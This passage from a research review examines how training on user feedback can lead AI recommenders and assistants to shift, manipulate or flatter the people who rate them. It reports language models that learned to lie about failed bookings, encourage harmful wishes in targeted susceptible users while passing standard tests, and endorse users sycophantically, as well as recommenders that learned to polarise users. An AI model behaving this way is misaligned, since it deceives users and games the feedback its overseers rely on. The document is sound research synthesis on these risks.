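Repeated retraining can reward a system for changing its users even if the system chooses only one item at a time. Carroll and colleagues discuss recommenders that choose the item with the highest predicted session watch time, as YouTube's did in 2016. Repeatedly deploying the system, measuring the results and refitting the predictions is a standard way to solve a long-horizon problem. If the predictions are accurate enough, the system converges on the policy that full reinforcement learning would find.

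Bob's case shows how this happens. Suppose the system does nothing apart from occasional random trials, and its developer scores each choice by Bob's total over three steps. At first, converting him scores −190, compared with 30 for doing nothing. He gives −100 when the system converts him, −100 when it then withholds conspiracy theories, and 10 after he reverts. But the developer also learns from the trials that a believer values being given more conspiracy theories, so the first retraining teaches the system to keep supplying them to believers. Converting Bob then scores 100, so the next retraining teaches the system to convert him.

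An assistant's developer could create the same process by scoring individual answers by whether the user came back the following week. Carroll and colleagues caution that real predictions contain errors, users change for other reasons, and recommenders often filter and reorder what the model selects. Nobody has measured how much these complications reduce the effect.

Choosing among several versions of a model is another way training could reward a system for changing its users. Krueger and colleagues tested this with *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth. In one test, a learner repeatedly chose between a selfish move and a cooperative one. The selfish move gained 0.5 points immediately but lost 1 point in the next round. The learner's own training counted only the current round, so it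 should always have chosen the selfish move. Cooperating would mean that it had learned to improve its own future conditions, which counting only the current round was supposed to prevent.

Ordinary short-horizon training passed this test. Adding selection often made learners cooperate, especially when the population was large and selection was frequent, because cooperative learners had higher scores when they were compared. Even without selection, a short horizon wasn't always enough to prevent cooperation. Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, settled on cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three out of five runs, although it was set to ignore future rewards. Its current move was correlated with its previous one, so cooperation tended to coincide with good conditions and seemed more rewarding than it was.

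Developers also select among versions of an assistant. If a company runs two versions for a month and keeps the one whose users return more often, it may select the version that changed its users, even if training rewarded each version only for individual answers. It may also select a version that drove away people who were hard to please. Krueger and colleagues distinguish changes in users from changes in the mix of users, and selection can reward both.

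The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, rotates learners among copies of the environment, so a learner that improves future conditions does not benefit from them. An assistant's developer could approximate this by regularly moving test users between versions. In the simple tests, rotation brought cooperation, the unwanted behaviour, close to its level without selection, although it still reached 20% in one setup. Rotation worked poorly in a simulated news service, where selection had produced larger changes in users' interests.

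*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chatbot whose developers trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or click thumbs-up. The predictions correlated strongly with the scores of their usual reward model, but the developers judged them unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning, partly because users often click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. They still use the predictions to help rank candidate answers. Ranking probably applies less pressure than reinforcement learning would, but it still favours answers that keep people talking.

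### Why single answers weaken the incentive

If training rewards an answer only for being chosen over another answer to the same request, it doesn't reward making the person a more generous rater later. Rating all answers more generously also doesn't change which of the two a person picks. It does raise thumbs-up ratings, so an assistant trained on those ratings over several turns can earn more reward when a user becomes easier to please.

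Some incentive to change users remains within each answer. Carroll and colleagues point out that reading an answer can change the rater's state of mind before they judge it. Training can therefore favour answers that persuade the rater through flattery, an authoritative tone or omitted information.

Training only on single answers removes a reason for the assistant to steer people towards flattery, but it doesn't break the loop. The side effect also remains, because none of the loop's four links requires the training objective to reward changing people.

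### Learning an objective from people the learner can affect

Carroll and colleagues assume that the reward functions are known. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study a system that has to learn its objective while acting on it. Their example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, because banking is easier to succeed in. The child adopts whichever career the first parent recommends.

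If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the child can choose an objective by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the learner's actions can shift, on average, the objective it ends up with. Suppose a banker can earn 10 points and a doctor 1, and the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career follows. A child who maximises reward still asks her, because 9 points is more than 1, even though the lost point makes asking her worse by both the banker's standard and the doctor's. They prove that for every riggable process, some relabelling of its rewards leads to this kind of certain loss.

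They also trained simple agents on a small grid, where an agent lost 0.1 points for each step. When the mother would say "banker", the riggable agent walked over to ask her before collecting its reward, although the answer was already certain. It earned 9.5 points, when going straight to the money would have earned 9.9. When both parents would say "doctor", it avoided asking either of them. Without an answer, it gave each career a 50% chance of being right, so it valued the banker's money at 4.9 points. By the correct standard, taking that money earned it −0.1.

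An assistant could rig its objective in similar ways if training covered both its answers and the later feedback that defines success. It might steer users towards asking for reassurance, which is easier to supply than accurate criticism, or avoid questions that might prompt them to ask for criticism. Ordinary RLHF limits this by fitting the reward model first and then optimising against it. Repeated rounds of data collection still let the assistant affect later reward models, but training doesn't reward it for doing so unless there is a long horizon or selection among versions.

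A system can gain by changing its objective even if the average objective stays constant. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess player that gets a reward for winning and plays white or black depending on a coin toss. Before the toss, it can reverse which side's victory earns the reward. The chance that its objective favours white is still 50%, but now it earns the reward by losing, which is much easier. They therefore recommend an *uninfluenceable* process, in which the objective depends only on facts about the world that the learner cannot change.

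One way to protect the objective from the system's influence is to base it on what people would have said if the system had never acted. The system cannot change a message written an hour ago, or the message someone would have written had nobody switched the system on. For an assistant, the equivalent is the rating a user would have given without having used it. Users who have already spent months with the assistant can't supply that rating, so a developer would have to estimate it. Armstrong and colleagues also note that a process people can modify while the system runs will almost certainly be riggable. Protecting the objective from influence therefore makes it harder to correct later.

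### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues match common training methods to the preferences each implicitly optimises. Reinforcement learning on a recommender's clicks optimises for the preferences a person has at each step, and training an assistant over a whole conversation with feedback after every turn would do the same. A single rating at the end of the conversation optimises for the person's final preferences. Fitting a reward model once and then optimising it over many simulated turns comes closest to optimising for the person's initial preferences. These matches rely on simplifying assumptions, including that the system can infer a person's state of mind from what it observes.

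They then compare eight objectives, including two of their own.

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Best policy for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those held at that step | Convert him, over three steps or more | Pays for making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those held at the end | Convert him, even over one step | Ignores all earlier objections |
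| Initial reward | Those held at the start | Do nothing, but keep him a believer if he starts as one | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those expected without the system | Do nothing | Doesn't let the system help people improve their preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at that step, but the policy may not alter how they evolve | Do nothing | May permit little except inaction |
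| Myopic reward | Those held now, counting one step | Do nothing, but keep supplying a believer | Misses delayed harm and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer treats as correct | Depends on the choice | Requires someone to identify the correct set |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to hold | Do nothing | Often permits only inaction |

Optimising a person's initial preferences keeps the standard fixed even if the person changes, but it can trap them in a life they come to hate. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. A system that optimises his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though, once a poet, he values each step at −10. Optimising natural-shifts or myopic reward leads to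 the same mistake.

Lock-in could affect an assistant too. A developer who kept using a reward model fitted to early users would keep training the assistant to suit those users' original tastes, even if they later had good reason to change their minds. Refitting the reward model might not help, because people whose preferences the assistant had kept in place might express the same ones again.

ParetoUD allows a policy only if every version of the person finds it at least as good as inaction. Among the allowed policies, it picks one where no alternative would be better for one version without being worse for another. This permits some influence. Taylor, for example, is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. All three versions of Taylor (stuck, cook and teacher) agree that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. In Bob's case, the two versions disagree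 so sharply that ParetoUD allows only inaction.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting influence on preferences instead of banning it, by capping both the total shift and the shift at each step. Both shifts are measured against a baseline, which in education might be the change a human tutor would have caused. Someone still has to choose the baseline and the caps.

Treating Bob's conversion as a failure of real-time reward faces two main objections. The first is that if Bob's scores are right, converting him does make him better off. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes scores from different versions of a person share a common scale, which philosophers and economists dispute. The second is that if the original Bob dreaded conversion that much, he should have given it a much lower score. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two versions would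 keep adjusting their scores indefinitely.

More fundamentally, rules that use only the scores can't always distinguish a welcome change from an unwelcome one. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she is energised she is glad of the nudges. If her scores match Bob's exactly, these rules must treat the two cases alike, even though many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob. Choosing a training target that separates the two cases requires information that the scores leave out, such as how each person would want their preferences to change.

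### Training language models on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would learn to exploit the people who rate it. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by another language model, and these users gave positive or negative feedback. The researchers then updated the model for the next round using KTO, which learns from separate good and bad ratings instead of comparisons between pairs of responses. The experiments used about 128,000 opening situations and conversations of one or two turns.

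| Setting | What earned good feedback | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as drug use | Encourage the wish |
| Booking help | Not mentioning that a booking had failed | Claim success or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice about a risky action | A pleasant experience after taking the action | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's view | Agree even with extreme views |

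These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, even though the starting model rarely showed most of them. Similar training also made larger Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, behave more harmfully.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded the bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users favour sound advice in their feedback. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful wishes, while treating everyone else properly. The result also held when the descriptions didn't say that those users were gullible.

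The choice of raters affects what a model can learn. A paid annotator who judges someone else's conversation usually leaves no clues about themselves in it, so the model can learn only what works on annotators in general. Users who rate their own conversations reveal something about themselves in their messages, so the model can learn to treat different kinds of users differently. A small group that rewards flattery could then get a very flattering assistant while the average user sees little difference.

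Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the therapy model scored no differently from the original. Mixing in safety data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, this filtering led the model to stop lying about failed bookings and instead discourage users from booking at all.

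Most of these results concern what Williams and colleagues call *feedback gaming*, in which the model learns what a user already rewards and supplies it without lastingly changing the user. Such results support the claim that training can amplify raters' existing biases, but they provide little evidence about whether assistants create new ones.

The advice setting comes closer to creating an incentive to influence users. Users who took the risky action had a good experience and could rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so training rewarded the model for changing what they did. But the researchers built that reward into the simulation and describe the setup as unrealistic. They also trained over as many as ten steps, where theory predicts a stronger incentive. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly above the level in the one- and two-step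 runs.

Later work extends the setting from individual users to audiences. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies misalignment that emerges when language models compete for an audience's approval, and points to growing interest in training models with simulated people.

Experiments with simulated users can show that training leads a model to find and exploit a weakness that some users have. They cannot show how common that weakness is among real people, because the researchers chose what share of users were susceptible and the prompts determined what those users rewarded. Williams and colleagues argue that even a tiny share is enough for a model to learn this behavior, and they cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which training on feedback led models to mislead real human evaluators. Neither argument rests on a test for lasting shifts in preferences. Each simulated conversation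 started with a new user, so no user could get used to the assistant over several sessions, grow tired of it, or stop using it.

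## Recommender systems that shift the ratings they learn from

Simulated users react however their designers decide, so only studies of real people can show whether a system changes the people who rate it. Such studies go back furthest for recommender systems. If a recommender's choice of films, videos or articles affects how people click on or rate them, the recommender learns partly from the effects of its own choices.

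### How a displayed prediction pulls a rating

Some sites show a predicted rating beside an item before the user rates it. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) asked people to re-rate films they had already rated, to test whether the prediction affects the rating. People who saw no prediction mostly repeated their earlier ratings. When people saw a prediction set one point above or below their earlier rating, their new rating tended to move toward it.

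Those people were recalling films they had already seen, so the prediction may just have filled gaps in their memory. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, instead studied ratings people gave immediately after watching or reading something new. They looked for *anchoring*, people's tendency to keep their judgments close to a number they have just seen. An earlier version, in the proceedings *RecSys 2011 Workshop on Human Decision Making in Recommender Systems* (Felfernig, Chen and Mandl, 2011), describes three experiments in detail.

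In the first, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. Some read that a recommender had predicted they would give it 4.5 stars, and others read that it had predicted 1.5. The researchers had made up both numbers. People who saw 4.5 before the episode gave it 3.48 stars on average, and people who saw 1.5 gave it 2.78. A control group without a prediction gave it 3.22. The gap between the high and low groups was 0.71 standard deviations, a medium-to-large effect.

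Some participants saw the number only after the episode had ended, and the gap was about the same (3.43 stars against 2.88). The number can't have changed how much these people enjoyed watching, so it probably affected them while they were choosing a rating. Others read that the recommender was in early development and that its prediction was tentative. For them the gap was only 0.25 stars, which could easily be chance. People therefore seem to give a number more weight when they trust its source.

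The second experiment used a working recommender and 197 new participants. For each participant, the recommender picked an unseen show with a predicted rating between 2.5 and 3.5 stars. Participants then saw the true prediction, a number 1.5 stars higher or lower, or no prediction. Those who saw the raised number rated the show 0.40 stars above the true prediction on average, and those who saw the lowered number rated it 0.12 below, a gap of 0.53 standard deviations. Showing the true prediction made almost no difference, since ratings averaged 0.13 stars above it when people saw it and 0.14 above it when they saw no prediction.

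In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and the researchers raised or lowered the predicted ratings shown to each person by up to 1.5 stars. On average, each star of distortion moved the person's rating by 0.35 stars. The relationship was linear, so small distortions had proportionally small effects. The correlation between the distortion and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but varied widely, from −0.27 to 0.87, so a few people's ratings moved away from the displayed prediction.

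These experiments show directly that a system can bias the ratings it learns from. They don't show a lasting preference shift, because nobody asked the participants to rate the same shows or jokes again weeks later without a predicted rating on the screen. If the effect depends on how the prediction is displayed, changing the display should reduce it. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found that graphical displays of the prediction biased ratings less than numerical ones did, although no design removed the bias. The bias arose partly because the prediction and the rating used the same scale.

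### Whether the distortion accumulates

As a rough calculation from the 0.35 figure, suppose a recommender predicts a film's rating one star too high, and each new prediction is the average of the latest ratings. The first viewers rate the film 0.35 stars too high, so the next prediction is 0.35 too high. The ratings after that are 0.12 too high, and the error soon disappears. Anchoring of this strength slows the correction of a mistake but doesn't make it grow.

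If a retailer keeps adding half a star to every prediction it displays, ratings settle 0.27 stars too high and the displayed predictions settle 0.77 stars too high. About a third of the displayed inflation then comes from users' own ratings. For the distortion to keep growing, each star of distortion in the displayed predictions would have to move ratings by at least a full star, or something other than anchoring would have to strengthen the effect. The two-answer illustration with drifting raters is an example of the second case, because each round of selection built on the previous one.

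Anchored ratings also make a recommender look more accurate than it is. If a prediction is one star too high and the viewer's rating moves 0.35 stars towards it, the measured error is only 0.65 stars. Many recommenders need to compare users, and anchoring makes this harder. Suppose two people both give a film four stars, one after seeing a prediction one star too high and the other after seeing a prediction one star too low. If each rating moved by the average 0.35 stars, their unanchored ratings would have been 3.65 and 4.35.

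The calculation assumes that the pull stays the same with repeated exposure. The workshop paper leaves open how far a recommender could move people if it kept giving them biased predictions.

### A recommender that learns to polarise its users

Anchoring can distort ratings even if the system gains nothing from it. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) study a recommender that gains from changing its users' opinions. They define *user tampering* as changing a user's opinions through recommendations as part of a policy to maximise long-term engagement. A recommender that does this is acting on an influence incentive.

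They argue that clicks depend on a state of the user that a recommender can't observe. Suppose two students click on the same three articles about student politics, one because she is interested in politics and the other because his friends are in the photos. Their records are identical, but she is more likely to click on an article about national politics. What users read can also change this hidden state, so a recommender trained on total clicks can get more of them by changing users as well as by showing them articles that suit their current state.

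Some proposed remedies for systems that tamper with their own reward don't help here, because the user changes while the reward remains a count of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that several of these remedies would require clicks to carry no information about the user's hidden opinions. A recommender couldn't learn anything useful from such clicks.

To test whether a standard algorithm would learn to tamper with users, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that recommends 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source. A moderately left-wing user, for example, starts with a 30% chance of clicking on an article from the left-wing source, 25% for the centrist one and 10% for the right-wing one. Whenever a user sees an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans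 based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media made people more polarised.

Tampering can increase a recommender's total clicks if enough recommendations remain after the user's preferences shift. If the recommender shows the moderately left-wing user 30 left-wing articles, it gets 9 clicks on average. Suppose, for illustration, that each right-wing article multiplies the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing one by 1.1. Showing ten right-wing articles first would raise that chance from 30% to the 75% limit and get about one click. The remaining 20 left-wing articles would get 15 clicks, for a total of 16. With only 14 recommendations, the same plan would get 4 clicks, compared with 4.2 from showing only left-wing articles.

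The trained recommender behaved much like this. With left-wing users, it tested their reactions to centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the session. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, despite their low click rate. It then exploited the polarisation it had produced. It tampered with all the simulated users except the centrist.

Kasirzadeh and Evans used a basic form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy, because the neural-network versions in commercial use might have missed it. Their experiment therefore shows that tampering was the best policy in this simulated world, but not whether a commercial system would find it. They also built the polarising reaction into the simulation, so the experiment can't show how strongly real readers react.

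Their test for tampering is whether the same training would have produced a different policy if recommendations couldn't affect users' preferences. This test seems too broad. A recommender that varied its suggestions because people tire of repetition would also fail it, even though most users would welcome the variety.

### Predicting a shift before deployment

A developer would ideally find out how a recommender will change its users before releasing it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose learning this from records of how users responded to earlier recommenders. The records contain only what each user saw and chose, so preferences have to be inferred. To make this possible, Carroll and colleagues assume a formula for how people choose. If $u$ stands for a user's current preferences and $x$ for the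 features of an item, the chance of choosing that item is proportional to

$$(\text{share of the item in what is on offer}) \times e^{\beta\, x \cdot u}$$

where $x \cdot u$ is how much the user values the item and $\beta$ is how consistently choices follow value. With two items on offer in equal numbers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

They then train a neural network to estimate a user's current preferences from their history. The formula turns the estimate into a predicted choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match the recorded choices. To forecast how a recommender would change users' preferences before anyone deploys it, they let it make an offer, draw a choice from the network's prediction, add both to the user's history and repeat.

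The forecast doesn't show whether a change in a user's preferences is good or bad. Carroll and colleagues therefore define *safe shifts*, meaning changes they are willing to trust, and treat large departures from them as suspect. One safe option is no change at all. Another is the change that would happen if the recommender picked items at random, which stands in for having no recommender. They call these changes *natural preference shifts*.

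One measure of how far a recommender departs from a safe shift is the difference between how much users value the chosen items under their current preferences and how much they would have valued them under the safe ones. For example, if a user's initial preferences are treated as safe, and the user now values an item at 8 but would have valued it at 1 under those initial preferences, the difference is 7.

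The penalty trains the recommender to maximise the sum of an item's value under the user's current, initial and natural preferences, equally weighted. An item with values of 8, 1 and 2 totals 11, so it ranks below one with values of 6, 5 and 5, which totals 16. The recommender no longer benefits from changing a user's preferences if the items they come to like are ones they would otherwise have disliked.

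Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because the test required knowing users' true preferences. These users gradually came to want what they expected the recommender to offer, much like the drifting raters in Wei and colleagues' model. The researchers also made users with certain preferences choose less randomly, so that shifting users toward those preferences raised engagement. The table gives average totals per user for recommenders trained directly on these simulated users.

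| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender achieved the highest engagement by shifting users' preferences until they liked content they would earlier have slightly disliked. The short-horizon recommender shifted preferences in the same direction but less far, even though its training gave it no credit for later clicks. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept users much closer to both safe standards but lost about 30% of its engagement. That loss is a more useful finding than the recommender's high sum, which is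 partly to be expected because training maximised it.

A company would have to train and evaluate its recommender with the learned model of users, because it can't observe their true preferences. The penalty still worked when the researchers trained the recommender this way. The penalised recommender's true sum was 15.52, against 3.36 for the unpenalised long-horizon version. The learned model ranked the two correctly but estimated the unpenalised one's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true value. The model could help a company choose between recommenders but make a harmful one look much safer than it is.

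The natural baseline comes from a random selection, which reflects whatever the catalogue contains. If most of the videos are sensational, a "natural" shift may be a shift towards sensationalism. The penalty also discourages changes that users would welcome.

### Altered recommendations and real attitudes

Both simulations assume that recommendations change people substantially. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in four randomised experiments with 8,883 participants, on a site built to resemble YouTube. In three of the experiments, participants first answered questions about their politics. A week later they watched a starting video on gun control or the minimum wage, then repeatedly chose the next video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. The recommendations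 came from YouTube's own network of suggestions. For some people, three of the four shared the political slant of the video they had just watched, and for others the four were split evenly between the two sides. The fourth experiment randomly assigned people to a sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but they had no detectable polarising effect on policy opinions, hostility towards the other party or trust in the media. The surveys could detect some effects, since the randomly assigned starting video did affect political moderates. Liu and colleagues also describe a longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues, which followed more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudges led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

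Liu and colleagues cite other experiments, including some that found polarisation, some that found none, and one suggesting that algorithms can help by shielding people from opposing views that would provoke a backlash. Kasirzadeh and Evans built this backlash into their simulated users. It may well occur in some settings, but the YouTube experiments showed no sign of a large average effect from a single session.

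The University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* reports an average session of 23 minutes. An experiment with a single session can rule out large immediate changes in most users, but not small changes that add up. With 1,000 people in each of two groups, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations, but it would almost certainly miss a shift of 0.01 per session. Over 100 sessions, such shifts would add up to a full standard deviation if none of them faded, but they wouldn't accumulate if each faded before the next session.

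An average can also hide a large change in a few people. If 2% of users moved by one standard deviation and the rest didn't move, the average would move by only 0.02 standard deviations. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out long-term effects or effects on small, vulnerable groups. They also tested recommendations from only one period, so earlier versions of YouTube's algorithm may have had stronger effects.

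A feedback loop depends more on people's tastes than on their attitudes. A person can keep the same view on gun control but develop a taste for angrier videos, and the recommender would learn from that taste. People who received slanted recommendations watched different videos, but this may only reflect which videos they were offered. To test for a change in taste, researchers could offer both groups the same videos afterwards and compare their choices.

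### From chosen items to written answers

The anchoring experiments probably carry over best to assistants, because they concern the act of rating. An assistant's rating screen usually displays no predicted score, but the answer may contain a judgment. An assistant that calls a business plan excellent gives the user an opinion of the plan just before the user rates the answer. The effect could be weaker than in the experiments, because verbal praise isn't on the same scale as a star rating, or stronger, if users trust the assistant more than participants trusted the recommender. Side-by-side comparisons should be less affected, unless only one answer contains such a judgment.

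Contamination is harder to detect with assistants. Thousands of people rate the same film, so researchers can vary the predicted rating they display and compare the ratings people give. An assistant writes a new answer to each request, often suited only to that user, so researchers usually have no second rating to compare.

Carroll and colleagues' method applies only partly to AI assistants. When an assistant shows two answers side by side, the developer knows which options the user had and can model the choice with the Bradley–Terry formula. In ordinary conversation, the user sees one answer and usually leaves no rating. The developer would then need a model for inferring the user's preferences from silence, a rephrased question or an abandoned conversation.

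Safe shifts also need a different baseline for assistants, because a system that produced random text would not be an assistant. A developer could compare its users with people who use a plain assistant that never changes, or with people who use no assistant. But if the plain assistant is somewhat flattering, the comparison would treat the taste for flattery it produces as natural.

The null results from YouTube don't rule out larger effects from assistants. A recommender can only choose from existing videos made for a wide audience, while an assistant can write an argument about a user's own plan in reply to that user's words. Most people probably care more about praise for their own work than about another video on the minimum wage, but the video experiments can't show whether caring more makes their preferences easier to change.

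A change in one user's preferences also affects recommenders and AI assistants differently. A recommender can quickly adjust a person's feed to their clicks, so a single user whose taste has changed can change what they see. Assistant training usually pools ratings from many people, so one changed rater has little effect on the next assistant unless many others change in the same direction, or unless the model learns to treat users like that one differently, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

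## How people rate agreeable assistants after one session

In several experiments from 2026, researchers studied ratings of assistants directly by randomly assigning people to assistants that differed in how much they agreed, then asking for ratings straight away. These experiments mainly test the first link of the loop, whether raters rate agreement more highly than its quality justifies. They also give some idea of how much agreement people want.

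### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and several open models. On average, the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did, but the gaps behind that figure are in percentage points. In reply to 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models about 87% of the time, more than twice as often.

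The models also endorsed behaviour that most people would criticise. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, using only posts where the community had ruled against the poster. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. In one case quoted by The Decoder, a technology news site, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable", while the top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home.

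Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four Reddit dilemmas and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The agreeable version of the chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

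The table shows how much the agreeable version changed each answer, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Imagined dilemma, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dilemma, stated author varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
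| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effect on willingness to repair also appeared in the letters people wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

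The quality ratings matter most for training. In the live chat, the agreeable chatbot led by 0.46 points, about a third of a standard deviation, judging by the width of the confidence interval. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random user of the agreeable chatbot would give a higher rating than a random user of the critical one about 59% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that 59% into a score lead of 0.37. Training would then raise the agreeable answer's share from 50% to 86%, given the same optimisation strength as in the business-plan example. This is a rough guide, because each participant rated only one chatbot rather than comparing two answers side by side.

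Whether the agreeable assistant's lead in ratings counts as agreement bias depends on which advice was better. In the imagined dilemmas, the agreeable reply contradicted the community's verdict. If the community was right, people rated the worse advice higher, so agreement must have raised the rating by more than the measured lead. In the live chat, nobody knows who was right, and some participants may have deserved the endorsement they got.

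Participants seem to have been responding to the assistant's judgement of their behaviour rather than to its warmth. In the first experiment, a friendly, human-like tone made no significant difference to ratings of quality or to people's intention to return.

In the second experiment, participants rated the same text 0.64 points higher in quality when they believed a person had written it, but this belief didn't significantly change how much the text affected their judgment of the conflict. Users who give advice a low rating may therefore still be influenced by it.

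Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters reward agreement more when they wrote the request themselves, and these results allow a rough check. Agreeable assistants had a smaller lead in quality ratings when people discussed their own conflicts than when they imagined someone else's, which is the opposite of what the conjecture predicts. But the conflicts differed, people discussed their own in a live chat but rated a single reply to the imagined ones, and participants in the imagined dilemmas were asked to take the author's point of view.

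Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral condition because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore can't show how much of the gap in ratings comes from people liking endorsement and how much comes from them disliking criticism. A reward model trained on comparisons between endorsing and critical replies would learn the same gap either way. But if people mainly dislike criticism, an assistant that already avoids it would get little improvement in ratings from flattering them more.

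### Comparisons with an ordinary assistant

An experiment needs to include an assistant that behaves as it normally would to show whether people rate endorsement higher or criticism lower than usual. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline version had no special instructions. The "objective" version had to judge claims on their merits and respectfully hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The "soft" sycophantic version looked for reasons to support the user and criticised very gently, while the "hard" version put agreement ahead of accuracy.

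Naveed and Fain first tested the four versions without human participants. All four answered between 53% and 54% of ordinary knowledge questions correctly, so the instructions hardly affected accuracy on these questions. The versions differed much more when a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer.

Each of 200 people then talked with one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. The last two columns of the table show how much higher people rated each version than the objective one, on a five-point scale.

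| Version | Accepted the user's framing of a situation | Correct after repeated challenges | Lead in respect | Lead in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 20% | 82% | – | – |
| Baseline | 50% | 60% | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Soft sycophantic | 59% | 45% | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Hard sycophantic | 72% | 9% | 0.81 | 0.52 |

People rated the objective version clearly lowest and trusted it less than the baseline. The other three versions received similar ratings, though some abandoned a correct answer far more easily than others. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline on respect, satisfaction or trust.

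People may have rated the objective version lower for its manner as well as for disagreeing, since its instructions changed both. Cheng and colleagues found little effect of tone, but they compared warm and neutral wording. A chatbot that points out flaws in someone's reasoning for several turns may seem rude, even if neutral wording doesn't. The results also don't show that people preferred wrong answers, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in policy discussions, where reasonable people disagree.

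The objective version may also have been less pleasant to use because it left more people less sure of their opinions. Participants' confidence in their opinion fell in 14% of discussions with it, compared with 4% with the baseline, although this result was no longer quite significant after correction for multiple tests. People may rate a conversation poorly even when it usefully shows them that their argument is weaker than they thought.

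In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the versions. Those who used the objective version added about 15 words to each draft, compared with 7 to 9 words for the others. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Their final quality didn't differ detectably between the more and less agreeable versions, though the task was easy.

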